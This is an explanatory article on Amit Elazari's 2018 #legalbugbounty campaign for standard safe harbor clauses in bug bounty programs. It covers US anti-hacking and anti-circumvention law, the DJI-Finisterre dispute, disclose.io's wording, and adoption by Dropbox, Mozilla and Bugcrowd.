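# Amit Elazari's #legalbugbounty campaign for standard safe harbor terms

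## The legal risk in bug bounty terms before 2018

Amit Elazari ran the #legalbugbounty campaign in 2018, while she was a doctoral candidate at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. She had found that companies invited outside security researchers to break into their products under contracts that usually left the researchers open to lawsuits or prosecution for doing so. She proposed that companies adopt one standard clause giving researchers explicit legal permission to test their systems, much as software projects share a handful of open-source licenses.

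A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organization to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) tells outsiders how they may look for flaws and report them, with or without payment. Many organizations use a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts their programs and policies, manages the payments and serves as a contact point in disputes. Elazari reported in *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, a set of slides from August 2018, that HackerOne alone had more than 800 programs and $30 million in payouts.

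### Why the owner's permission matters

Good-faith security research is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. From the outside, it can look just like an attack. A researcher might probe a login page or take a program apart to see how it works, and under US law, the owner's consent often determines whether that is an offense.

The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or in excess of it. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, describe the risky conduct as accessing someone else's device without the owner's permission. A company's web servers belong to the company (or to its hosting provider), so its consent largely determines whether a test of its website is lawful. The law is less clear for devices that the researcher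 has bought. The statute does not specify whose authorization counts, and *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) finds that this leaves at least a little room for a manufacturer that keeps ownership-like control of a product to argue that its consent is also necessary.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing measures, such as encryption or password checks, that restrict access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so decrypting a gadget's firmware to look for flaws can violate the section even if the researcher copies nothing. According to Saligrama's class notes, *Cfaa Dmca and Security Research* (2021), the act's exception for security testing covers only testers authorized by the owner of the computer or network. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, including one for good-faith security research,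 but these expire after three years and don't protect against a CFAA claim.

The remaining legal risk is contractual. End-user licenses and terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated access, and a researcher who agreed to them may be in breach. The company wrote these prohibitions, so it can lift them. Breach of contract is a civil matter and can't by itself lead to prison, but *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* notes that such terms often serve as a step toward a different claim, including one under the CFAA. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the US and the UK who had run into legal risk. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that researchers brought up contract law far more often than any other area, with the CFAA and the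 DMCA next.

Lawsuits were not necessarily common. Park and Albert write that companies often decide against suing researchers because it is expensive and hurts their reputation, and that organizations with mature security programs are less likely to threaten to sue. They think large organizations without much security expertise are more inclined to answer a report with a cease-and-desist letter. For most researchers, then, the realistic danger was a threatening letter based on unsettled law, which was still a serious problem for someone without a lawyer.

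### Elazari's survey of program terms

Elazari read the terms of bug bounty programs and found that they usually specified which systems a researcher could test, but seldom addressed whether the company was authorizing access for the purposes of the CFAA and the DMCA. A safe harbor is policy language that protects a researcher who follows the policy from legal action by the organization. In her slides, Elazari called it "the exception not the standard".

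It is hard to tell how rare the exception was, because she did not describe her sample. In July 2017, writing for Tripwire, a security company, she referred to a survey of "tens" of legal terms. By August 2018 she had read "hundreds". She did not list the programs, explain how she chose or classified them, or count how many granted authorization in that article, in the slides or in the abstract of her academic paper. Her wording also varied. She wrote that companies "often" put hackers in legal harm's way in the 2017 article, but only "sometimes" in *Hacking the Law* (2018), the abstract of a January talk. Her examples do establish that well-known companies were using defective terms.

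One defect was a line telling researchers to comply with all applicable laws, for which Elazari cited the terms of Twitter, Yahoo, AVG, Google and Netgear. Whether a researcher complies with the CFAA depends on the company's permission, so researchers couldn't meet this requirement on their own if the company never granted permission. A court might accept that an invitation to test is itself permission, but a researcher would have to argue this after the company had already turned hostile. A single sentence in the policy granting permission would have avoided the problem.

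License terms added to the legal risk. Some programs treated submitting a bug as accepting the company's end-user license, and those licenses usually prohibit the testing that the program invites. Elazari cited the antivirus company AVG, whose license barred users from reverse engineering or decompiling the product, and from attempting "unauthorized access" to the product or connected networks by hacking, spoofing or getting around its protections. A researcher could at least argue that the bounty program authorized the access, but the ban on reverse engineering was not limited to unauthorized work. Anyone who took AVG's software apart to find a flaw, and then reported it, had apparently broken the license.

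The terms were also hard to find. Programs linked from one contract to another and left legal conditions several clicks away from the page that described the bounty. Elazari complained in 2017 that companies expected hackers to become legal experts and reconcile tens of pages of conflicting terms.

HackerOne's platform-wide rules did not fill the gap. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) examined them in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* and found only high-level guidance that deferred to each program's own policy on the important points. The rules told researchers to review that policy before submitting a report, but did not tell them to do so before they started testing, which is when the legal exposure begins.

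*Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018) gives Elazari's explanation for this risk. She argued that bug bounties were a case of "private ordering," in which private parties make rules through contracts where legislatures and courts have not made clear ones. Anti-hacking law was murky and overbroad, she argued, so industry had built its own regime for security research out of form contracts. She considered this a step forward and thought the bounty economy could not survive without such contracts. But companies and platforms drafted the contracts alone, in several layers, and offered them to individual hackers without negotiation. They used the terms to shift the risk of civil and criminal liability onto the researcher instead of authorizing access. In her slides, she added that hackers, companies, platforms and outside vendors have different legal and economic interests, so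 a researcher could not count on the platform to bargain for better terms either.

This account is plausible, though careless drafting would produce much the same terms. A company lawyer who pastes "comply with all applicable laws" into a bounty policy may be shifting risk on purpose or may just be using the usual boilerplate. The difference matters somewhat, because a ready-made clause helps much more with carelessness than with a deliberate choice.

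### What others had counted

Elazari's survey lacks a count of legal clauses, but Laszka and colleagues provide one for a single platform, HackerOne. In January 2016 they downloaded its 111 public program policies, excluding HackerOne's own, and could get a detailed history for 77. Of those 77, 17 had a clause telling researchers when the organization may, or may not, sue. Elazari described these as 17 programs promising not to take legal action, which she called a partial safe harbor. Because the study's definition is slightly wider than that, 17 is best read as an upper limit on the number of promises. The share could be 22% of 77 programs or 15% of 111, because the study's diagram of overlapping clauses, described as covering all 111, also adds up to 17 legal clauses. Either way, most programs made no such promise, and a promise not to sue does not amount to authorization.

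The same study measured how hard the policies were to read. Their mean score was 39.6 on the Flesch Reading-Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. That corresponds to some college education, and law review articles frequently score in the 30s. Eighteen policies scored below 30, which is "very difficult" in the study's classification.

The available data do not show that legal clauses attract more bug reports. Programs with a legal clause resolved an average of 134 bugs a year, compared with 50 for programs without one, but most of that gap appears to reflect other differences between the programs. In a regression on 54 programs that also accounted for bounty size, program age, website traffic and other features of the rules, the legal clause had no statistically significant effect.

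Before 2018, there was little evidence of how much researchers cared about these legal risks. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, observed that the well-known cases of legal action against researchers were anecdotal. The largest survey came from a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 414 people answered the researcher questionnaire, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Elazari dated the survey to September 2015, when the agency convened the wider process, but Rapid7 (2016), a security company that took part, was still inviting people to fill in the questionnaires in April 2016.

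The 60% figure counts respondents who ticked "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action" when asked what reasons for hesitation came to mind in deciding whether to report a flaw. They could tick as many reasons as they liked. Ticking this one did not mean they refused to report, and 92% of all respondents said they generally coordinated disclosure in some form. The working group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier as such, though it might push researchers away from their usual choice. It had recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal networks, and it expected to over-represent people with experience of disclosure. Such a survey would tend to miss anyone who had given up on reporting flaws altogether.

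Interviews by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, give more direct evidence of what researchers did. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams interviewed 20 researchers for a report that came out in spring 2018. Half were academics, according to the CDT announcement reproduced in Schneier's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018). Hall and Adams asked a few initial subjects to suggest others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. In the passages that Elazari quoted, half of the researchers (about ten) named the CFAA as a primary source of risk, and more than half of those (at least six) avoided some research because of it. Nearly half named the DMCA. A sample this small, recruited by referral, can't give a rate for the whole field, but it does show that some people dropped research rather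 than take the risk.

The researchers interviewed also disagreed about the kind of license terms that Elazari objected to. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that some avoided any product that required agreement to terms of service, because they feared that a breach would expose them to liability under the CFAA, while others thought such terms were unenforceable and continued their work.

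### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

Elazari opened and closed her 2018 slides with a dispute that arose from a bug bounty program with hardly any terms. In late August 2017, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced rewards of $100 to $30,000 for flaws in its software (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). DJI did not specify which of its systems were in scope, according to SecurityWeek.

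Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who specialized in drones, found that DJI had exposed the private keys for its website certificates and its firmware encryption in code on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. According to Gizmodo Australia's summary of his account, he began talking to DJI on September 2 and asked whether its bug bounty program covered its servers. Synek reports in *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty* that, according to Finisterre, DJI told him the flaw was covered. DJI offered him the top reward of $30,000.

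DroneLife reported that DJI presented a confidentiality agreement after the fact, that Finisterre found it unacceptable, and that a threat of legal action under the CFAA damaged the relationship. DroneXL (2026), in a later retelling, counts more than 130 emails and reports that four lawyers separately called the agreement "extremely risky". Finisterre turned down the money and published an 18-page account of the affair in November 2017.

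DJI's public position shifted over the following days. On November 16, DJI (2017) called him a "hacker" who had refused standard terms and threatened the company. In a further statement, printed by The Next Web (2017), DJI acknowledged sending him a draft letter from its legal department that warned him about unauthorized use of data he found on its server. On November 25, DJI (2017) gave its fullest account, denying that it had threatened him or required his silence. It wrote that the letter was an unsigned draft and that he had kept negotiating without complaint for two weeks after receiving it. According to DJI, the last draft of the agreement would have kept him quiet for only 90 days, and he had accepted that in principle before ending the talks on his own. DJI added that it had paid almost a dozen other researchers.

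Both sides agree that DJI's legal department wrote a letter raising possible violations of law, and that it reached a man who was negotiating a reward for reporting the problem. Calling the letter a draft probably did little to reassure him. It is harder to judge who was being reasonable about the confidentiality terms, since the four lawyers may have been looking at an earlier version than the one DJI described.

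DJI later rewrote its terms, and Elazari showed the new clause in her slides. It grants researchers "limited 'authorized access'" to DJI's systems under the CFAA, in accordance with the program's terms, and waives claims under the DMCA and other relevant laws. If someone else takes legal action, DJI will make it known that the researcher complied with the policy, a commitment that closely follows sample wording from the US Department of Justice. If this clause had been in place in September 2017, Finisterre could have pointed to written permission when the letter arrived. The dispute might still have continued, because the permission extends only as far as the program's terms, and DJI had not published a list of the systems they covered. To show that his find was in scope, Finisterre would have had to rely on the assurance that, by his account, DJI had given him when he asked. DJI also objected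 to what he did with the data, and permission to enter a system does not determine how much a researcher may download or keep.

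## What the standard clause says and what it protects

Much of the wording that Elazari promoted came from the US government. *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), by the Department of Justice's cybersecurity unit, included three sample statements for organizations that wanted to invite vulnerability reports. An organization that adopts them promises not to sue over accidental, good-faith violations of its policy, and not to report unintentional ones to law enforcement. It declares that conduct consistent with the policy is "authorized" under the CFAA. If a third party takes legal action against someone who followed the policy, the organization will tell the public or the court that the person complied.

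The declaration of authorization does the most for a researcher because it bears on whether the access was an offense at all. A promise not to sue only removes one possible plaintiff. The Justice Department expected a program that clearly described authorized conduct to make a violation much less likely. But it called its framework "assistance, not authority" and said it created no enforceable rights, so a researcher gains nothing from it until an organization puts the authorization into its own policy.

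### What Elazari added

The framework covers online systems and does not address legal issues that may arise from hands-on examination of software, devices or hardware. This is probably why its authorization statement names only the CFAA. When Elazari reproduced the three statements in her August 2018 slides, she added the DMCA and "applicable anti-hacking laws such as Cal. Penal Code 502(c)", and marked the addition as her own. Section 502(c) is part of California's computer crime statute. Without the reference to state law, a company could concede that a researcher had permission under federal law and still try a claim under state law.

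Her template, which she published in a repository kept by a collaborator known as EdOverflow, also dealt with conflicting license terms. A company's user agreements still apply to researchers, but the bounty terms prevail wherever the two are inconsistent. This helps only if the bounty terms explicitly authorize something that the license forbids. If a license bans reverse engineering and the bounty terms don't mention it, a company could argue that the two don't conflict.

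A flaw in one company's product may be in a component from a supplier that hasn't promised the researcher anything. Under another clause in Elazari's wording, the company running the program will not share a report with a third party until it has obtained that party's commitment not to pursue legal action. The clause also warns researchers that the company can't authorize out-of-scope testing on a third party's behalf.

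GitHub (2019) built on this template. It said one of its lawyers had started from EdOverflow's repository and modified it extensively, drawing on discussions with security researchers, Elazari's research, and Bugcrowd's and Dropbox's policies. Under its current terms, GitHub may give an affected third party non-identifying content from a report, but only after notifying the researcher and getting a written commitment that the third party will not sue or contact law enforcement. GitHub will not share the researcher's name or email address without their written permission.

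This improves on Elazari's version, which would have let a company hand over the name once the supplier had agreed not to sue. A supplier can break that promise, but suing is harder when it doesn't know the researcher's name. GitHub does warn that a court could order it to share information despite its objections. Neither clause covers a supplier that refuses to make the commitment. Read literally, GitHub's clause would then bar the company from sending the report on, which might leave the supplier's other customers exposed to the flaw.

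### The disclose.io wording

disclose.io, the open-source project that Bugcrowd and Elazari launched in August 2018, publishes a clause called *Safe Harbor* that organizations can attach to an existing policy. It applies to research "conducted under this policy", so its value depends on the scope and rules set out elsewhere in the document.

The clause first treats such research as authorized under "any applicable anti-hacking laws", which covers state and foreign statutes without listing them. The organization also promises not to "initiate or support" legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. The Justice Department's sample stopped an organization from suing or complaining to the police. The word "support" in the standard clause also stops it from volunteering help in someone else's case.

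In the next line, the company gives the same authorization under anti-circumvention laws and promises not to bring a claim for getting around technology controls. The line after that exempts researchers from any restriction in the terms of service or acceptable use policy that would interfere with security research. This is more direct than Elazari's precedence rule because it applies even when the bounty terms don't mention a particular technique. However, it doesn't name the end-user license, the document she had criticized at AVG. A company with a separate license should add it to the list or use disclose.io's longer policy template, under which the policy prevails over any other applicable terms.

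The organization then describes the research as lawful, helpful to the security of the internet and conducted in good faith. This statement can't make the research lawful, but it is still useful because the organization would struggle to argue the opposite later, and a researcher could show it to a prosecutor.

After these assurances, the clause requires researchers, "as always", to comply with all applicable laws. Elazari had objected to this requirement in other companies' terms, which left out the permission that the organization grants here. With that permission, the researcher can obey both the policy and the CFAA. The researcher must still obey other laws, such as those against extortion or misuse of personal data.

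A company could still argue that breaking any law, including by violating another company's rights in its servers, puts the research outside the policy. This argument looks weak because the clause says that researchers are "expected" to comply with the law and does not expressly make compliance a condition of authorization. A drafter could easily remove the doubt.

The remaining lines closely follow the federal framework, including its promise about legal action by third parties. Under the clause, researchers who are unsure whether a test is allowed should ask through an official channel before going further. The final note limits the safe harbor to legal claims that the organization controls.

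disclose.io also offers a shorter version, *Simple Safe Harbor*, which differs in one respect that matters. It treats research as authorized if the researcher makes "a good faith effort to comply" with the policy. The longer clause authorizes research conducted under the policy and, for accidental violations, promises only to take no legal action. A researcher who slips out of scope by mistake thus has a better argument for authorization under the shorter text.

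### One test under three policies

disclose.io distinguishes a partial safe harbor, in which the organization promises not to take legal action, from a full one. In a full safe harbor, according to *Level 4 — Full Safe Harbor*, the organization "explicitly grants permission to test" and adds exemptions from anti-hacking law, anti-circumvention law and its own terms. An invented case makes the difference easier to see.

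Suppose a researcher tests a retailer's shopping app. The retailer's bug bounty program covers the app but excludes its staff website. The researcher bypasses a protection on the app's code, unpacks the app, and finds that it stores receipts at an address that turns out to be on a hosting company's servers. They send a few test requests there. Another request, to the retailer's own server, unexpectedly redirects to the staff website and returns an employee's record. The researcher stops and reports everything.

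If the retailer has published only license terms, which ban reverse engineering and unauthorized access, the researcher can argue that the bounty program implied permission to test the app, but has little defense for the unpacking or the staff website.

Suppose the retailer has promised not to take legal action against anyone who follows its policy. That promise should prevent a suit over the app tests. It may not cover the staff website, because the researcher did not follow the policy there, unless the retailer has also promised to forgive accidental violations. A general promise not to take "legal action" would also cover the unpacking, unless it were limited to hacking claims.

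The full disclose.io clause permits the researcher to test the app and includes an exemption for unpacking it. Its promise not to take legal action covers the accidental visit to the staff website.

| Possible claim | License terms only | Promise not to sue | Full clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer sues over tests of the app | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Retailer sues over unpacking the app | Open | Depends on wording | Closed |
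| Retailer sues over the staff website | Open | Depends on wording | Closed |
| Hosting company sues over its servers | Open | Open | Open |
| Prosecutor charges tests of the app | Open | Open | Strong defense |
| Prosecutor charges the staff website or hosting servers | Open | Open | Open |

"Open" means that the policy doesn't prevent the claim, which might still fail. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the CFAA, notes that the Act covers intentional access and allows civil claims only by those who suffer qualifying damages. The unplanned redirect may not have been intentional access, and the hosting company might struggle to show enough damage from a few harmless requests. Good motives are a less reliable defense. In *Van Buren v. United States*, as Ropes & Gray explain, the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they take information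 from off-limits areas of a computer, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The test here is whether the staff website was off-limits. Shim and Chen (2024), in *Leading Cybersecurity NGO and NYU TLP Clinic Collaborate to Improve Protections*, reported that their law school clinic had revised disclose.io's policy template to reflect the ruling, but that the revision had not yet been published.

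The retailer can't remove the researcher's criminal exposure afterwards by declaring that it had no objection. The Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) arose from a 2016 breach at Uber, in which hackers used stolen credentials to download the names and driver's license numbers of some 600,000 people. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, and they signed a confidentiality agreement that described the break-in as research. A jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. He argued on appeal that the agreement had authorized the access retroactively, but the court held that authorization depends on the situation "at the moment of access".

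*A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, objected that the decision takes away organizations' power to manage their own systems. The objection has some force for a researcher who strayed by accident and reported it at once, but the facts of Sullivan's case support it poorly. The rule also protects researchers, because the Ninth Circuit reasoned that if companies could change authorization after the fact, they could also withdraw it, and a test that was permitted at the time could later become a crime. Sullivan petitioned for review in March 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Sullivan v. United States* (2026).

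In a footnote to the same opinion, the judges declined to decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize access in advance, which the whole approach depends on. Their reasoning favors the researcher, since they relied on earlier cases that equate authorization with receiving permission, and a published policy is a fairly plain way to give permission. But the "strong defense" in the table is inferred from that reasoning and the text of the Act, and this court has not confirmed it.

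In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge researchers under the CFAA for good-faith security research, whether or not a company has published a safe harbor. For tests of the hosting company's servers, this policy may matter more in practice than any clause. But the department can change the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

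### The argument for one standard

Elazari wanted companies to use the same clause instead of writing their own. Her model was Creative Commons, a set of ready-made copyright licenses that authors attach to their work so that readers can quickly see what they may do with it. In *#legalbugbounty*, she argued that standard terms would give researchers less to read and make them more aware of the terms. Companies and platforms would spend less on drafting, since their legal concerns were mostly alike, though she allowed that government and financial organizations might need adjustments. The standard would also be a benchmark, making it easy to see which companies had not adopted it.

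Elazari expected this visibility to start a "race-to-the-top" in which companies competed for researchers by offering better terms. In April 2018, she suggested in The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* that the best hunters would affect the whole market if they refused to join programs without safe harbor. She worried that platforms could not force their clients to change. In Tripwire's *Bug Bounties True Safe Harbors*, she had urged hackers to go further and bargain collectively over their legal rights.

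The drafting argument is the most convincing of these. Few companies have reason to invent their own wording for a CFAA authorization, and a lawyer who has never invited hackers can start from text that others have already reviewed. The standard clause saves researchers less reading than the comparison with Creative Commons suggests. A researcher who recognizes it can skip that part of the policy, but must still read which systems are in scope and which techniques are banned, because these differ at every company. A careful researcher would also compare the clause's wording, since GitHub modified the template extensively and disclose.io's own two versions treat accidental violations differently.

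There was little evidence for competition. Laszka and colleagues had found no significant link between legal clauses and bugs resolved, though without a recognized standard, security researchers in 2016 may not have noticed which programs offered protection. Elazari's argument that a visible benchmark would change their behavior could still be right, but this finding doesn't support it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* later repeated the Creative Commons comparison and gave programs that adopt its standard statement a badge on their pages, which at least makes the difference easy to see.

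### Rights, scope and good faith

A more serious weakness in the comparison with copyright licenses is that a company may own only part of what its app runs on, whereas someone who applies a Creative Commons license to a photograph usually owns the photograph. The Department of Justice gave the example of cloud storage. The data sits on the provider's servers, possibly beside other customers' data, and without an agreement with the provider, the organization may have no authority to let anyone else test those servers. The department advised organizations to leave such systems out of the program or get additional authorization first, and to have a lawyer check whether the service contract already allows or prohibits the testing.

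Elazari's project called on companies to secure access to third-party components for researchers. In TechTarget's *Disclose.io launches vulnerability disclosure 'safe harbor'*, she named the need to obtain rights in all assets, together with careful scoping and drafting, as the main practical barrier to adoption. A company can copy the standard clause in minutes, but a large one could take months to find out who owns every server behind an app and ask each owner for permission.

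Scope determines how much of that work falls on the researcher. The federal framework lets an organization list the included systems, list the excluded ones, or open everything the public can reach. A broad invitation can easily include servers that the organization has no right to offer. A short list of domain names is safer for the company, but a domain name doesn't show whose machine is behind it. The retailer in the example could have prevented the problem by naming the receipt servers and stating either that the hosting company had agreed to testing or that researchers must not test them.

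If the retailer had got this wrong, the researcher would have had little recourse. GitHub states that it will not defend or indemnify researchers against third parties, and the disclose.io clause doesn't include a promise to do so. A statement that the researcher followed the policy may persuade a supplier to drop a complaint, but it doesn't cover the researcher's legal fees.

Elazari told TechTarget that the conditions attached to a safe harbor work for both parties, because authorization that depends on following the guidelines shows the hacker what the rules are, and anyone who intentionally breaks them loses the protection. In a post for Bugcrowd that same month, she added that clear language helps organizations avoid extortion and damage to their reputation. According to HackerOne, a statement authorizing research may also help distinguish a test from a data breach that the company has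 to report under some privacy laws.

Her answer works for deliberate violations but is less helpful when the two sides disagree about whether a violation was deliberate. The published texts handle such disputes differently. GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and counts asking beforehand strongly in a researcher's favor. HackerOne argues that an organization should not decide this alone, and that both sides should turn to common research practice if they can't agree. The disclose.io clause does not specify who decides, so a researcher who did not ask first may have to prove good faith in court and pay for a lawyer, an expense the safe harbor was supposed to spare them.

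## From conference talks to platform defaults, 2017 to 2019

Elazari was talking to hackers about bounty contracts before she proposed a standard clause. On July 25, 2017, she gave a 25-minute talk at BSidesLV, a community-run security conference in Las Vegas. In the abstract, she asked hackers to unite and negotiate better terms, but did not propose a common text. Her Tripwire article announced a second talk for July 28 at Skytalks, a side event of the hacker convention DEF CON. By January 18, 2018, when she spoke at the USENIX Enigma conference in Santa Clara, she was also urging the industry to standardize its legal terms in light of the Justice Department's new framework. The department's sample language seems to have given her a basis for a standard text.

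She spoke at BSidesSF that April. In August 2018 she presented her survey at USENIX Security in Baltimore and gave another talk, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, at a smaller USENIX meeting there. The same month she gave *Internet of Laws Navigating to IoT Hacking Legal Landscape* at DEF CON's IoT Village, an introduction to the laws that might apply to hackers of connected devices.

It is unclear whether she also spoke in 2018 at Black Hat, a large commercial security conference in Las Vegas. The biography for her August talk at USENIX Security lists RSA, Enigma, BSidesLV and Skytalks but not Black Hat, though it could easily have omitted a talk given the same month. A 2021 biography does list Black Hat, and Black Hat's *Amit Elazari* (2024) is a speaker page for the 2024 conference, but neither places her there in 2018. Black Hat held a panel on security law in 2018, but *Black Hat USA 2018*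 (2018), an announcement by the law firm Crowell & Moring, names only the firm's own partner as a panelist.

### Dropbox's policy

The file-hosting company Dropbox published a new vulnerability disclosure policy on March 21, 2018, which its head of security announced in *Protecting Security Researchers* (Evans, 2018). The policy's legal pledges closely followed the Justice Department's sample statements, including the statement that research consistent with the policy counts as authorized under the CFAA. Dropbox also promised not to bring a DMCA claim over such research.

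Other terms protected Dropbox. The company would not negotiate bounties under duress, told researchers what to do if they came across someone else's data, and asked for reasonable time to fix a flaw before the researcher made it public. Evans's summary doesn't mention an exemption from Dropbox's terms of service, a condition disclose.io later set for a full safe harbor.

Dropbox let anyone copy the text, and Evans invited other companies to use it. He added that Dropbox would take "an unfavorable view" of potential suppliers that had no disclosure policy, or had one that did not protect researchers. Elazari hoped that good hackers would avoid programs with bad terms, but a software supplier may care more about losing a large customer. Pressure from customers could also help with flaws in suppliers' components, where Dropbox's own promise does not bind the supplier. But Evans did not make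 a protective policy a condition of purchase, and he did not report that any supplier had lost a contract or changed its policy.

Evans credited HackerOne's policy guidelines, the Justice Department framework and recent Senate testimony on vulnerability disclosure. He did not name the witnesses, but they probably included Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive, who had testified before a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier (*Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs*, 2018).

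Evans did not mention Elazari either. But CyberScoop's *Dropbox revamps vulnerability disclosure policy, with hopes that other companies follow suit* reported that Elazari had "successfully lobbied" Dropbox earlier that month to add the DMCA pledge. CyberScoop did not give a source, so the account may be her own. It is believable, because the Justice Department's sample covers only the CFAA and Elazari was arguing for protection under both the CFAA and the DMCA.

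The #legalbugbounty repository dates from March 29, eight days after Dropbox's announcement, so Dropbox can't have taken its text from there. It could, however, have drawn on Elazari's talks or on what she told the company directly. Elazari (2018) released the material in *Legal bug bounty* under a license that lets anyone reuse it without credit, which makes it hard to tell how many companies copied her template.

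Boing Boing's *Dropbox has some genuinely great security reporting guidelines* praised most of the policy but objected to its basic design. Dropbox had promised not to use the CFAA or the DMCA against researchers who followed its rules, which left it free to use them against anyone who didn't. Boing Boing argued that no company should have this power over people who publish facts about its mistakes. It wanted Dropbox to promise never to use either law to punish a disclosure, even if the researcher had ignored the guidelines.

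Evans had already answered part of this. He wrote that Dropbox does not "gate" researchers who want to publish the details of a flaw, and that it would be wrong to use a policy or a bounty to muzzle them. Researchers therefore don't need Dropbox's approval for an article or a talk. But it is less clear whether the policy still protects someone who publishes before Dropbox has had the reasonable time it asks for. If it doesn't, Dropbox could sue over the access that led to the discovery without objecting to the publication. The promise Boing Boing wanted would have removed this doubt, and Dropbox could have made it while keeping its claims against people who copy customers' files.

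The objection is weaker as an argument about testing. Dropbox stores other people's files on its servers, so it has good reason to decide which tests outsiders may run on those servers. Boing Boing's case is stronger for a device that the researcher has bought and takes apart at home, because without section 1201 the manufacturer's permission might hardly matter. The same criticism applies to Elazari's template and to any other safe harbor that covers only people who follow the company's policy.

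### disclose.io and the first adopters

In April 2018, The Parallax reported that Elazari had found only four bug bounty programs with safe harbor terms in line with the Justice Department framework. Nearly 60 researchers and journalists also asked vendors to stop suing people for disclosing flaws, in a letter the Center for Democracy and Technology published on April 10.

Mozilla had run a bug bounty program since 2004, but did not announce explicit safe harbor terms until August 1, 2018. *Safe Harbor for Security Bug Bounty Participants* (2018) first narrowed the program's scope by telling researchers not to access, modify, delete or store users' data. Mozilla then promised not to "threaten or bring" legal action against anyone who made a good-faith effort to comply, and said it considered their research authorized under the CFAA. The promise not to threaten is useful because a letter can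 frighten a researcher even if no lawsuit follows. Mozilla said the new terms partly wrote down its existing practice, so that practice may have changed less than its policy.

disclose.io launched the next day. According to Bugcrowd (2018), it built on #legalbugbounty, Dropbox's work and the Open Source Vulnerability Disclosure Framework, an earlier project of Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw. The new project was meant to be legally complete but readable by people without legal training or whose first language was not English. It was also meant to protect program owners as well as researchers.

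An organization that displayed the disclose.io logo committed to a set of core terms. It also had to define the scope of permitted research, provide an official communication channel and have a formal disclosure policy. Bugcrowd's later documentation, *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*, describes such items as recommendations.

Bugcrowd's press release put the number of adopters at "around 18" companies, while Elazari put it at "around 19" in a post on the same day. By the time TechTarget covered the launch that week, her list had 21 organizations. TechTarget named Bugcrowd, Dropbox, HackerOne and Mozilla as having adopted safe harbor terms.

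These figures cover programs whose wording followed the Justice Department's guidelines and also addressed the DMCA, so they don't mean that 21 organizations had adopted disclose.io's text. Dropbox and Mozilla had announced their terms before disclose.io launched. TechTarget was describing organizations' own programs, so its inclusion of HackerOne among the adopters did not cover the hundreds of programs HackerOne hosted for customers. HackerOne's own terms did not give researchers permission to test those customers' systems.

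The increase from four programs to 21 in under four months is substantial, even if Elazari had missed some in April. The August standard was probably also stricter, since it included the DMCA. But the adopters were still a tiny part of the market. In her August slides, Elazari put HackerOne at more than 800 programs and Bugcrowd at more than 700. Even if all 21 adopters were among those roughly 1,500 programs, they made up only about 1.4% of the total. The true share is uncertain because some companies ran programs independently and the platform totals may include private programs, whose terms outsiders can't read.

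### Bugcrowd makes the terms opt-out

Elazari had worried in April that platforms couldn't force their clients to change their terms. Bugcrowd largely avoided the need to force them by making disclose.io language the default in program briefs, the documents that tell researchers what a program covers. Bugcrowd's Jason Haddix announced the change on December 3, 2018. Customers could still remove the language.

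Before this, a company would normally adopt a safe harbor only if someone there knew about the problem, found suitable wording and persuaded the lawyers to approve it. Under the new arrangement, Bugcrowd customers would get one by default. Bugcrowd wrote that its staff also discussed safe harbor with every client while preparing the brief, including the removal of any terms that would interfere with good-faith research.

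A default is a good remedy if companies omit the clause by oversight. Elazari seems to have thought that most did, at least by the launch, when she said in the press release that companies "usually unintentionally" omitted safe harbor language. Her academic work makes the harsher argument that companies were using contracts to shift risk onto hackers. In 2019, the description of a NorthSec conference talk about disclose.io, *Fixing the Internet's Auto-Immune Problem*, also called the omission unintentional and noted that many programs still lacked the language.

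On May 2, 2019, Bugcrowd reported that "almost all" new companies had kept the protections, but it didn't give a percentage or the number of companies. Without those figures, we can't tell how many programs the default added or compare the result with Elazari's 21. Bugcrowd took the high acceptance as a sign of how companies now thought of hackers. That may be part of the reason, but people tend to keep defaults, and a company that left the text alone may not have thought about hackers' legal rights at all. Why a company kept the terms makes little difference to the researcher, provided that the company had the right to authorize tests on everything in scope.

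The default appears to have applied only to new programs. The December announcement referred to "all" Bugcrowd programs, but the 2019 post referred to new ones. The case of Atlassian, an Australian software company, supports the narrower reading. Atlassian launched its bug bounty program in July 2017, and Bugcrowd named it program of the year in both 2018 and 2019. Atlassian did not announce a safe harbor clause until April 30, 2019, almost five months after Bugcrowd changed the default.

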